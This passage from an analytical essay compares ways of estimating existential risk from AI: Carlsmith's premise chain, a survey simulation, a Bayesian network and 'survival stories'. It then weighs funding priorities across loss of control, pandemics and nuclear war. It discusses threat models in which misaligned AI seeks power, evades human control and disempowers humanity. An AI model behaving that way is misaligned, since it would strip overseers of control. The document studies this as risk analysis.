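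None of these tests resembles the essay's problem closely enough to settle whether its method is accurate. They do suggest that splitting a question works better than answering it whole, at least when the parts are easier to research. The first factor therefore benefits more than the other two, because it has been forecast the most.

### A chain of six premises

Carlsmith's decomposition was the model for much of the later work, including many entries to the two contests. It has six premises, each with a probability that supposes the ones before it are true. In simplified wording, they are:

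| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| By 2070, people can build, at an affordable cost, highly capable AI systems that make plans and understand their own situation | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and deploy such systems | 80% |
| Systems that don't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that do but still look attractive to deploy | 40% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in unintended and very damaging ways | 65% |
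| This grows until humanity as a whole is permanently disempowered | 40% |
| That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product is 5.1%. Carlsmith thought that power-seeking scenarios outside these premises might add a percentage point or two, and he later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

Both contests took AGI by 2070 as given, so a fair comparison leaves out Carlsmith's first premise. If the systems he describes are roughly equivalent to AGI, his estimate becomes 7.9%. That is higher than the essay's 5.7%, even though his deadline for the catastrophe is much earlier. The gap is also wider than the one between the headline figures, 5% and 6%.

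### Four answers from one survey

Bates, a health economist who entered the Future Fund's contest, considered the wide disagreement among Carlsmith's reviewers and argued that people overestimate the risk because they multiply a middle value for each factor and ignore the spread around it.

He surveyed 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk, 14 of whom described themselves as experts, on a version of Carlsmith's premises. Multiplying the typical answers gave 18.7%. He then simulated 5,000 forecasts, each made by picking one answer at random for each question, usually from different people, and multiplying them. Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord had used the same technique to study why humanity has seen no sign of alien civilisations.

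About half of the imaginary forecasts gave a risk below 3%, because a single low factor makes the whole product low. If four factors are 60% and one is 10%, the product is about 1%, and a sixth factor of 100% can't raise it. About 5% of the forecasts gave a risk of at least 50%. Bates concluded that humanity probably lives in a low-risk world, and his headline figure was 1.6%.

That figure is a geometric mean of odds. To calculate it, Bates converted each forecast to odds, multiplied the odds together, took the appropriate root and converted the result back to a probability. This method gives very low forecasts a lot of influence. It has worked well for pooling different people's opinions about the same question, because someone who says 0.01% may know something that someone who says 1% does not.

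The objection is that the simulation's results represent possible worlds, and the probability of an event across possible worlds is an ordinary average. In the example of the dangerous and safe worlds, the risks are 31.5% and 0.06%. The geometric mean of their odds corresponds to a probability of 1.6%, which happens to match Bates's headline figure, but the ordinary average is 15.8%, and that is the share of futures that end in permanent loss. Anyone who bet against permanent loss at odds based on 1.6% would expect to lose heavily. The overall risk can be substantial even if the world is probably safe, provided the dangerous possibility is dangerous enough.

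Bates thought either average could be defended and wanted readers to look at the whole distribution instead. This is good advice for understanding uncertainty, but the contest asked for a single probability, and the ordinary average, 9.6% in his simulation, is the better choice for that.

Another objection is to mixing different people's answers at random. Suppose an optimist gives each of six premises 10% and a pessimist gives each 99%. Their totals are one in a million and 94%, which average 47%. If a simulation mixes their answers at random, the average falls to under 3%, because nearly every simulated forecast includes some of the optimist's low numbers. Mixing is reasonable if each person is right or wrong about each premise separately, but not if the optimist has one general reason for doubting them all.

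When a commenter suggested checking this, Bates recalculated the totals with each person's answers kept together. The table shows both versions:

| | Answers mixed at random | Each person's answers kept together |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean | 1.6% | 2.3% |
| Ordinary average | 9.6% | 17.3% |

Some people skipped questions, so the two columns don't cover exactly the same answers, but keeping each person's answers together nearly doubled the ordinary average. People who gave a high probability to one premise tended to do so for others, like the forecasters in the two-world example. Estimates calculated from the same 42 people's answers differ by a factor of ten, and most of the difference comes from the choice of average.

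### Causes that the factors share

Bates accepted that his simulation was fragile if the factors were related. Pilditch, a specialist in modelling complex inferences who entered the same contest, represented those relations directly in a Bayesian network. This is a diagram of propositions, with arrows running from each cause to the things it affects. Every proposition has a table that gives its probability for each combination of its causes. A computer can then work out the probability of any proposition from all the others.

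Pilditch's network starts with five propositions, such as whether a workable design for AGI exists and whether the people deploying it understand the system they are putting it into. These affect five more, including whether the AGI has misaligned goals, whether it can evade human control and whether people have an incentive to build it. The last proposition is that an existential catastrophe occurs.

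His inputs for 2070 show why shared causes matter. There is a 65% chance of a workable design, and without one the AGI can neither have misaligned goals nor escape control. Each of these two dangers has a 44% probability, taking into account how well people understand the surrounding system. Multiplying the two probabilities would put the chance of both at about 20%. The network gives about 31%, because either danger requires a workable design, which makes the other more likely.

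Pilditch allowed for uncertainty in the inputs by drawing 10,000 sets of values for each year and running the network on each set. The probability of catastrophe was 1.7% by 2070 and 6.5% by 2100. Given that someone has built an AGI, the probabilities were 5.3% and 11.2%.

A network handles dependence better than a chain, but it requires more numbers, and Pilditch describes some of his as plausible placeholders that experts should examine. One is his 20% probability that, by 2070, the AGI will be operating in a system with enough connections to dangerous equipment to make a catastrophe possible. His network allows no catastrophe without this, so his 1.7% estimate rises or falls in direct proportion to the 20%, and the rest of the network cannot correct an error in it. Raising the 20% to 40% would give 3.4%.

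### Counting the ways to survive

All of these methods describe how a disaster could happen, which invites critics to call each step speculative. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, ask instead how humanity could avoid destruction over the next few thousand years. They consider four possibilities:

- scientific barriers prevent anyone from building extremely powerful AI;
- humanity bans the research that would lead to it;
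- extremely powerful AI exists, but its goals prevent it from destroying humanity;
- people reliably detect and disable any system that has destructive goals.

They picture these as layers of protection, any one of which is enough. Humanity is destroyed only if all four fail, so the probability of destruction is the product of four chances of failure, each of which supposes that the earlier layers have failed. If every layer has a 50% chance of working, the result is:

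0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.0625, or 6.25%

If each layer has a 10% chance of working, the probability of destruction is 66%, and if each has a 90% chance, it is 0.01%. Someone who puts the most faith in AI having acceptable goals, and gives the layers chances of 10%, 20%, 50% and 40% in the order above, gets 21.6%.

Cappelen and colleagues conclude that the risk is at least 5%, because a much lower answer requires great confidence in particular layers. For example, suppose there is an 80% chance that science or a ban prevents extremely powerful AI. To keep the risk below 5%, the chance of surviving such AI if it does arrive must be above 75%. This is a useful challenge to anyone who rejects the risk without saying what would prevent it, but it doesn't rule out low estimates. A reader who thinks an AI disaster would be hard to cause may reasonably have 90% confidence in more than one layer,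 and multiplying the small chances that each layer fails then gives a much lower risk.

The same compounding makes the paper's result very sensitive to disagreement. A person who gives each layer a 10% chance of working considers destruction 6,561 times as likely as a person who gives each layer 90%. The paper mistakenly applies this factor to survival. The two people's estimates of survival, 34% and 99.99%, differ by a factor of less than three.

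Cappelen and colleagues note that AI systems will be harder to control if they are in conflict with people. Oversight is therefore less likely to work in cases where the systems' goals have failed to protect humanity. If someone gives oversight a 50% chance of working in general but 25% in those cases, the 6.25% rises to 9.4%. Using 50% for those cases would be the same mistake as using the average chance of recovery for catastrophes caused by loss of control.

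### What each decomposition can show

These results are less comparable than they look, because they answer different questions:

| Decomposition | What it estimates | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too* | Unrecoverable catastrophe due to loss of control, given AGI by 2070 | 5.7% |
| Carlsmith | Existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 | 5%, later above 10% |
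| Bates | Existential catastrophe from an out-of-control AGI at any time | 1.6% to 17.3%, depending on method |
| Pilditch | Existential catastrophe from misaligned AGI by 2100, given that someone has built AGI | 11.2% |
| Cappelen and colleagues | Destruction of humanity by AI within a few thousand years | At least 5% |

Only the essay's method compares loss of control with catastrophes in which people remain in charge. Carlsmith, Bates and Pilditch estimated the risk from AI that humans fail to control, so their totals exclude wars fought with obedient AI. Cappelen and colleagues' total could include such wars, but they don't separate them from other causes. The essay is also the only one of the five to include recoverable catastrophes. By its figures, more than half of all AI-related catastrophes are recoverable, so a method that looks only at the final outcome leaves most of them out.

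The trade-off is that the three factors give little information about how a catastrophe comes about. If someone discovered a cheap way to make AI systems safe, they could identify which premise in Carlsmith's chain it would change. In the essay's product, it would change all three factors by amounts that the formula doesn't specify. The scenario tree has a stage for alignment, but it covers only futures that end in catastrophe, so it can't be used to estimate how many catastrophes better alignment would prevent.

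In the survival stories, Cappelen and colleagues also count humanity as destroyed if AI becomes so dominant that people can no longer make meaningful choices, whether or not anyone dies. They don't count a world in which AI holds political power but leaves people a good deal of freedom in their private lives. Their total therefore includes some permanent losses that the essay's product omits because too few people die to meet its threshold for a catastrophe.

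## Using the factors to set priorities

Putera and his co-authors wanted their figures to change how Open Philanthropy spent its money. Their final table splits unrecoverable risk almost evenly, since 5.7 percentage points come from loss of control and 6.0 from catastrophes in which people stay in control. *Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too* therefore argues that a funder concerned mainly with misaligned AI should also pay for protection against pandemics and nuclear war that AI makes worse.

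For pandemics, they suggest tighter limits on AI in dual-use research, which could help people either cure diseases or spread them, and stronger international agreements on biological weapons. For nuclear war, they suggest giving leaders more time to decide whether to launch. Under a policy of launch on warning, a country fires its missiles when its sensors indicate an attack, before any warhead has landed, so its leaders have only minutes to find out whether the warning is false. Governments could abandon the policy or at least suspend it in peacetime. Putera and his co-authors thought Open Philanthropy was best placed to fund this work because it already made grants on both AI and biosecurity.

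### Was the work already under way?

The researcher David Manheim replied in the comments that Open Philanthropy's biosecurity programme already gave a good deal of attention to AI. One of the co-authors answered that they had searched the organisation's grant database in May 2023 and found nothing. Manheim explained that the money went to people and groups working on biological risk in general, and that Open Philanthropy also employed several people working directly on the topic.

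In his reply, he disputes that there was a gap to fill, but not the even split. The recommendation depends on both. A list of grants is poor evidence of a gap, because a grant to a biosecurity group pays for whatever the group works on, including any work on AI, and the database entry may not mention AI.

Manheim was less convincing about nuclear war. He thought everyone already agreed that AI should be kept away from nuclear weapons, which left little to do except make sure politicians know how little anyone understands these systems. But that agreement doesn't give leaders more time to decide, and AI could make war more likely in other ways, such as by speeding up the design of new weapons. He also objected that the essay ignored cyberattacks, and the co-author admitted they hadn't thought about them.

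### How even is the split?

The first factor, which people have argued about most, makes no difference to the comparison. If F stands for the first factor, loss of control's part of the unrecoverable risk is:

(F × 0.35 × 0.63) / (F × 0.35 × 0.63 + F × 0.65 × 0.35) ≈ 49%

F appears in every term, so it cancels. Someone who lowers it from 26% to 10%, or to 1%, still gets 49%. A funder who has already decided to work on AI-related catastrophes can therefore compare the two kinds without estimating how probable a catastrophe is. That estimate is needed to choose between AI and malaria, because F determines how much AI risk there is to reduce. F also no longer cancels when permanent losses without a catastrophe are included, because they have to be added to each side separately.

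The other inputs matter a great deal, especially the essay's assumption that 35% of catastrophes without loss of control are unrecoverable. The table shows loss of control's share of the unrecoverable risk for several values of that rate, with the third factor held at 63%.

| Second factor | Others unrecoverable 35% of the time | 20% | 10% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 49% | 63% | 77% | 87% |
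| 50% | 64% | 76% | 86% | 93% |

The essay's even split is the lowest figure in the table. Putera and his co-authors checked that their conclusion would hold if catastrophes were permanent more often than they had assumed. The conclusion is more likely to fail in the opposite case, where wars and plagues are permanent less often.

There are good reasons to think so. Metaculus users gave only a 5% to 8% chance that a nuclear or biological catastrophe would kill 95% of humanity. *Extinction of the human species*, a 2025 review of the research, finds it unclear how plausible it is that nuclear war or pandemics would cause extinction, though it considers them probable and harmful enough to justify strong efforts to prevent them. On the other hand, a catastrophe can be permanent without causing extinction. A war could end with a dictatorship that uses obedient AI to stay in power for good, and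 the essay's category includes such cases. Anything from 10% to 35% seems defensible, so loss of control's share could be anywhere from half to about three quarters, even if the estimate for the second factor is right.

At 77%, the recommendation is weaker but still holds, because unrecoverable catastrophes without loss of control would have a probability of 1.7% (26% × 65% × 10%), which few people would call negligible.

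### A tenth off any factor

Suppose a funder cares only about the essay's answer to the contest question, 5.7%. Cutting any one of the three factors by a tenth, whatever its size, cuts the product by a tenth, to about 5.2%, if the other two stay the same.

A funder needs to know the cost of cutting each factor by a given proportion, because comparing percentage points is misleading. One point off the first factor lowers the product by 0.22 points, while one point off the third lowers it by only 0.09. The first factor is not always the better target, though, because a point is a larger proportion of 26% than of 63% and may cost more to remove. If $100 million would take either 2 points off the first factor or 4 points off the third, cutting the first is the better buy, since 2 out of 26 is nearly 8% and 4 out of 63 is a little over 6%.

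Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg recommend the same rule in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (2020). They split the probability of extinction into three factors of their own and advise asking which factor the available money could halve the most times. A probability close to 100% is usually a poor target. Their example is a large asteroid impact, after which a global catastrophe is almost certain, so it makes more sense to deflect asteroids beforehand or to secure food supplies for afterwards.

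### Why a smaller share is not the goal

The rule assumes that a funder can change one factor without changing the others, which is rarely possible for the essay's first two factors. The table shows how three hypothetical successes would change the essay's figures.

| | Essay's figures | Half of loss-of-control catastrophes prevented | Half of the others prevented | Every recoverable catastrophe without loss of control prevented |
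|---|---|---|---|---|
| First factor | 26% | 21% | 18% | 15% |
| Second factor | 35% | 21% | 52% | 60% |
| Unrecoverable fraction of all AI-related catastrophes | 45% | 41% | 50% | 77% |
| Existential risk from loss of control | 5.7% | 2.9% | 5.7% | 5.7% |
| Total existential risk | 11.7% | 8.9% | 8.7% | 11.7% |

Halving loss-of-control catastrophes, which lowers both of the first two factors, cuts total existential risk by roughly a quarter, from 11.7% to about 8.9%.

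Halving the probability of the other catastrophes has a slightly larger effect on the total, but it raises the loss-of-control share from 35% to 52%. The share rises because loss of control makes up more of the remaining risk, even though people are no worse at controlling AI. The higher second factor exactly offsets the lower first factor, so the answer to the contest question doesn't change.

The last column shows the effect of preventing every recoverable catastrophe that doesn't involve loss of control. This would be an enormous achievement, but existential risk would stay at 11.7%. The unrecoverable fraction would rise from 45% to 77%, so anyone who looked only at that fraction would wrongly conclude that the world had become more dangerous.

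The second factor would therefore be a bad target. A funder could lower it from 35% to 21% by halving loss-of-control catastrophes, but doubling all other catastrophes would lower it just as much and raise existential risk to nearly 18%.

For setting priorities, it is better to merge the first two factors and keep a separate product for each kind of catastrophe:

P(C, L | AGI) × P(U | L, C, AGI) + P(C, not L | AGI) × P(U | not L, C, AGI)

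With the essay's figures, this is 0.091 × 0.63 + 0.169 × 0.35, or about 12%. The arithmetic is the same as before, but preventing half of the wars and plagues now halves only the 16.9% and leaves the loss-of-control product unchanged.

### Prevention, response and resilience

Cotton-Barratt and his co-authors' three factors describe stages in a disaster, and each stage has a layer of defence. Prevention reduces the chance that a catastrophe happens at all. Response reduces the chance that it grows into a severe global catastrophe. Resilience reduces the chance that a global catastrophe ends in extinction. The probability that a particular risk causes extinction is then:

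p = c × g × e

Here c is the chance that the risk gets past prevention, g the chance that it then gets past response, and e the chance that it then gets past resilience.

The essay's terms fit this scheme fairly well. The 9.1% probability of a loss-of-control catastrophe corresponds to c × g for that kind of disaster, so both prevention and response can lower it. The 63% corresponds to e, although it covers every kind of permanent loss and e covers only extinction. The second factor has no counterpart because it concerns the cause of a disaster rather than a stage of it. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues suggest handling several risks at once by calculating a separate product for each, as in the formula above.

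The table gives an example of a measure for each layer.

| Layer | Loss of control | Engineered pandemic | Nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevention | Limit what AI systems may do and reach on their own | Screen orders for synthetic DNA | End launch on warning |
| Response | Monitor AI systems and keep a working means of stopping them | Test waste water for new pathogens and stockpile protective equipment | Keep lines open between enemies so that they can agree to stop |
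| Resilience | Keep the skills and equipment to run essential services without AI | Maintain isolated, self-sufficient refuges | Prepare to grow food in a nuclear winter |

The layers aren't equally useful against every danger. An epidemic grows in many small steps, so people have repeated chances to intervene, and an early response achieves far more than a late one. *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)*, a chapter of the nonprofit 80,000 Hours' guide to careers that do good, describes what such a response could involve. Laboratories would regularly sequence all the genetic material in waste water and flag anything growing exponentially, which would catch even an unknown virus. Protective equipment for essential workers and ultraviolet lights that sterilise the air would slow the spread while others made a vaccine.

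An AI that suddenly became much more capable might cause global damage in one or two large steps, leaving little time to respond. Cotton-Barratt and his co-authors note that resilience is also weaker against an opponent that can anticipate survivors' plans. If catastrophes in which an AI opposes recovery are permanent 90% of the time, e is near the level where halving it becomes very hard. Money spent on reducing the risk from loss of control therefore probably does more good in prevention and response than in resilience, whereas all three layers offer real opportunities against pandemics and war.

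Resilience has limits even without an opponent. Nick Beckstead, whose estimates shaped the first contest, has argued that new refuges would add little because submarine crews, isolated peoples and existing shelters already provide some protection. *No Place to Hide?*, a 2026 study, looked for the places most likely to withstand seven kinds of disaster, including nuclear war, pandemics and large cyberattacks. Australia did well against the widest range, but no place did well against all seven. Some of the qualities that help also conflict. For instance, isolation keeps out disease, but even Australia depends on trade.

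A funder with a large enough budget should usually spend on every layer, because once the cheapest improvements in one layer have been made, the next dollar does more in another. Cotton-Barratt and his co-authors admit that their analysis doesn't show how to divide money between different risks and that it ignores interactions. For example, travel restrictions during a pandemic might slow its spread but also delay research on a treatment.

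The essay mainly distinguishes catastrophes that involve loss of control from those that don't, but some measures reduce the risk of both. Air filters, for example, work equally well whether a terrorist or a misaligned AI released the pathogen. Suppose, for illustration, that a third of loss-of-control catastrophes would happen through disease. Biosecurity that stopped half of those outbreaks from becoming catastrophes would cut the existential risk from loss of control by a sixth, from 5.7% to about 4.8%, without making any AI system easier to control. The benefit could be smaller, since an AI that failed to cause a catastrophe with disease might try another method. Sienicki and Sienicki make the general point that blocking one path to disaster reduces overall risk only to the extent that other paths don't replace it.

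### What a funder must add

A probability measures the size of a problem, but a funder also needs to know how much an extra dollar or person would reduce it. That depends on the problem's tractability, meaning how easy it is to make progress on, and its neglectedness, meaning how little effort already goes into it. Neglectedness matters because the first people to work on a problem take the best opportunities.

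These can easily outweigh the split between the two kinds of risk. If loss of control accounts for 77% of unrecoverable risk, cutting that part by a tenth reduces the total about 3.4 times as much as cutting the rest by a tenth. The next dollar should still go to pandemics and war if the proportional cut it buys there is more than 3.4 times as large. With an even split, it should go wherever it buys the larger proportional cut. So the amount of work people were already doing, which was the basis of Manheim's objection, could determine the priority even if every probability in the essay were right.

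Neglect is hard to measure. 80,000 Hours estimates that about 1,000 people work on aligning and controlling AI, and that tens of people work on each of many other AI risks. In its guide, it estimates that total spending against the worst pandemics is probably under $10 billion a year, while its list of global problems gives $1 billion to $2 billion a year for preventing engineered pandemics. These two figures need not conflict, because they may count different things, but a funder who compared each with spending on AI safety would get very different impressions of how neglected AI safety is.

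Priorities also have to account for the harm of recoverable disasters. In the essay's model, 10.9 of every 100 futures contain a recoverable catastrophe without loss of control. Each kills at least 800 million people, so preventing all of them would save at least 87 million lives per future on average, even though existential risk would stay the same. The model excludes smaller disasters. According to the guide, Covid-19 probably killed more than 20 million people, about a fortieth of the essay's threshold.

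How much weight to give recoverable disasters depends partly on values. 80,000 Hours compares a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, after which civilisation recovers, with one that kills everybody. The second is about 1% worse to someone who considers only people alive today, but vastly worse to someone who also counts all the generations that would never exist.

The next table shows how this affects loss of control's share of the total harm. Each recoverable catastrophe counts as one unit of harm, and each permanent one counts for more.

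| How much worse a permanent catastrophe is | Others unrecoverable 35% of the time | Others unrecoverable 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| No worse | 35% | 35% |
| 10 times worse | 46% | 65% |
| 100 times worse | 49% | 76% |
| Only permanent catastrophes count | 49% | 77% |

With the essay's own figures, the weight makes little difference, because loss of control accounts for 35% to 49% of the harm at any weight. The weight matters much more if wars and plagues rarely cause permanent damage. Someone who cares mainly about people alive today would then attribute most of the harm to causes other than loss of control, while someone who cares mainly about the distant future would attribute most of it to loss of control.

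Recoverable disasters may also raise existential risk indirectly. Cotton-Barratt and his co-authors point out that two global catastrophes in quick succession could cause an extinction that neither would have caused alone. They compare this to the deadliest accident in aviation history, a runway collision between two planes. A terrorist attack at another airport had diverted traffic to the one where they collided, and the congestion kept the planes from taking separate routes as they normally would. *Extinction of the human species* supports the same concern, since a civilisation that avoids nuclear war and pandemics will have more resources and better cooperation for whatever comes next. An estimate of the third factor should in principle include such sequences, but someone who considers disasters one at a time will miss them.

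Finally, work on pandemics and nuclear war has benefits unrelated to AI. Putera and his co-authors cite Luisa Rodriguez's estimates of a 0.38% chance per year of a nuclear exchange between the United States and Russia, and an 11% chance that such an exchange would cause a severe nuclear winter. If those rates stayed constant, the chance of such a winter between 2023 and 2100 would be about 3%. Putera and his co-authors expect AI to increase that chance considerably, but their model counts only wars that AI helps to cause. Ending launch on warning would also help to prevent other nuclear wars, and funders should count that benefit.

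### Priorities in 2025 and 2026

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has greatly increased its spending on both AI and biosecurity. Its president, Emily Oehlsen, gives the figures in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026).

| Year | AI safety, security and building up the field | Biosecurity |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $168 million | $30 million |
| 2025 | $351 million | $65 million |
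| 2026 | On course for over $1 billion | Over $150 million so far |

The AI programme was more than five times the size of the biosecurity programme in both 2024 and 2025. In 2026, a single $160 million grant for AI alignment research was about as large as all the biosecurity grants made that year up to that point combined.

We can't tell from this ratio how Coefficient Giving divides the risk, because the biosecurity programme also covers dangers that could arise without AI, and spending depends on what there is to fund. Oehlsen's reasons for growing so quickly are that transformative AI may arrive within a few years and that new donors may soon enter the field, which organisations need time to prepare for. She says staff time is the main limit on what her team can achieve, so the money left over for a cause doesn't fully measure its neglect either.

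The biosecurity programme includes the overlap with AI, as the essay recommended. *Coefficient Giving is seeking proposals for biosecurity projects*, a call for applications that cwbakerlee (2026) posted in April, invites proposals for safeguards where AI and biology meet, such as screening DNA orders and detecting misuse of AI models. It also seeks ways to suppress transmission, such as air filters and stockpiles of protective equipment. The call warns that AI could help people make biological weapons and that AI systems might themselves use biotechnology to do harm, so it covers both sides of the essay's division. Most of this money goes to two of the defence layers, prevention and response.

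80,000 Hours has moved towards a broader view of AI risk. It had ranked AI as the top problem since 2016, but mainly because of systems whose goals conflict with human interests. In June 2025 it added AI-enabled power grabs near the top of its list and moved nuclear weapons into its entry on great power conflict, according to its *Updates to our list of the world’s most pressing problems* (2025). By January 2026, according to the copy in Small Wars Journal's *What Are the Most Pressing World Problems?* (2026), power-seeking AI ranked first, extreme concentration of power second and engineered pandemics third. A group of emerging challenges that includes gradual disempowerment ranked fourth, and great power conflict fifth.

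Two of the top three problems can therefore arise while people remain in control of AI, but the second, power grabs, is not one the essay chose to emphasise. A bloodless seizure of power would not count towards its first factor, catastrophe. 80,000 Hours thinks that so few people work on power grabs that an additional person might do more good there than on AI takeover, though it is unsure how probable or severe power grabs would be. The three factors can't account for this argument, because they don't measure how neglected a problem is. 80,000 Hours is also fairly sure that its ranking is wrong in some respects. It draws on advice from Coefficient Giving, so any agreement between the two is not independent confirmation.

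The EU's Code of Practice does not rank risks. Its *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) applies to companies that provide the general-purpose AI models with the greatest potential for large-scale harm. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, these companies must always assess four risks: loss of control, weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and manipulation. They must also look for other serious risks to public health, safety and fundamental rights. If a risk is too high, the company must reduce it and repeat the assessment until every risk is acceptable.

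A company following this procedure never has to estimate a loss-of-control share. A model that could help terrorists make a plague fails the test even if loss of control is ten times as dangerous. This works for a regulator, which can require a company to deal with all four risks, but a funder with a fixed budget still has to choose among them. The Code also applies only to the companies that sign it. It can require them to check whether a model would help someone build a nuclear weapon, but measures such as giving a president more time to decide whether to launch one are outside its scope.
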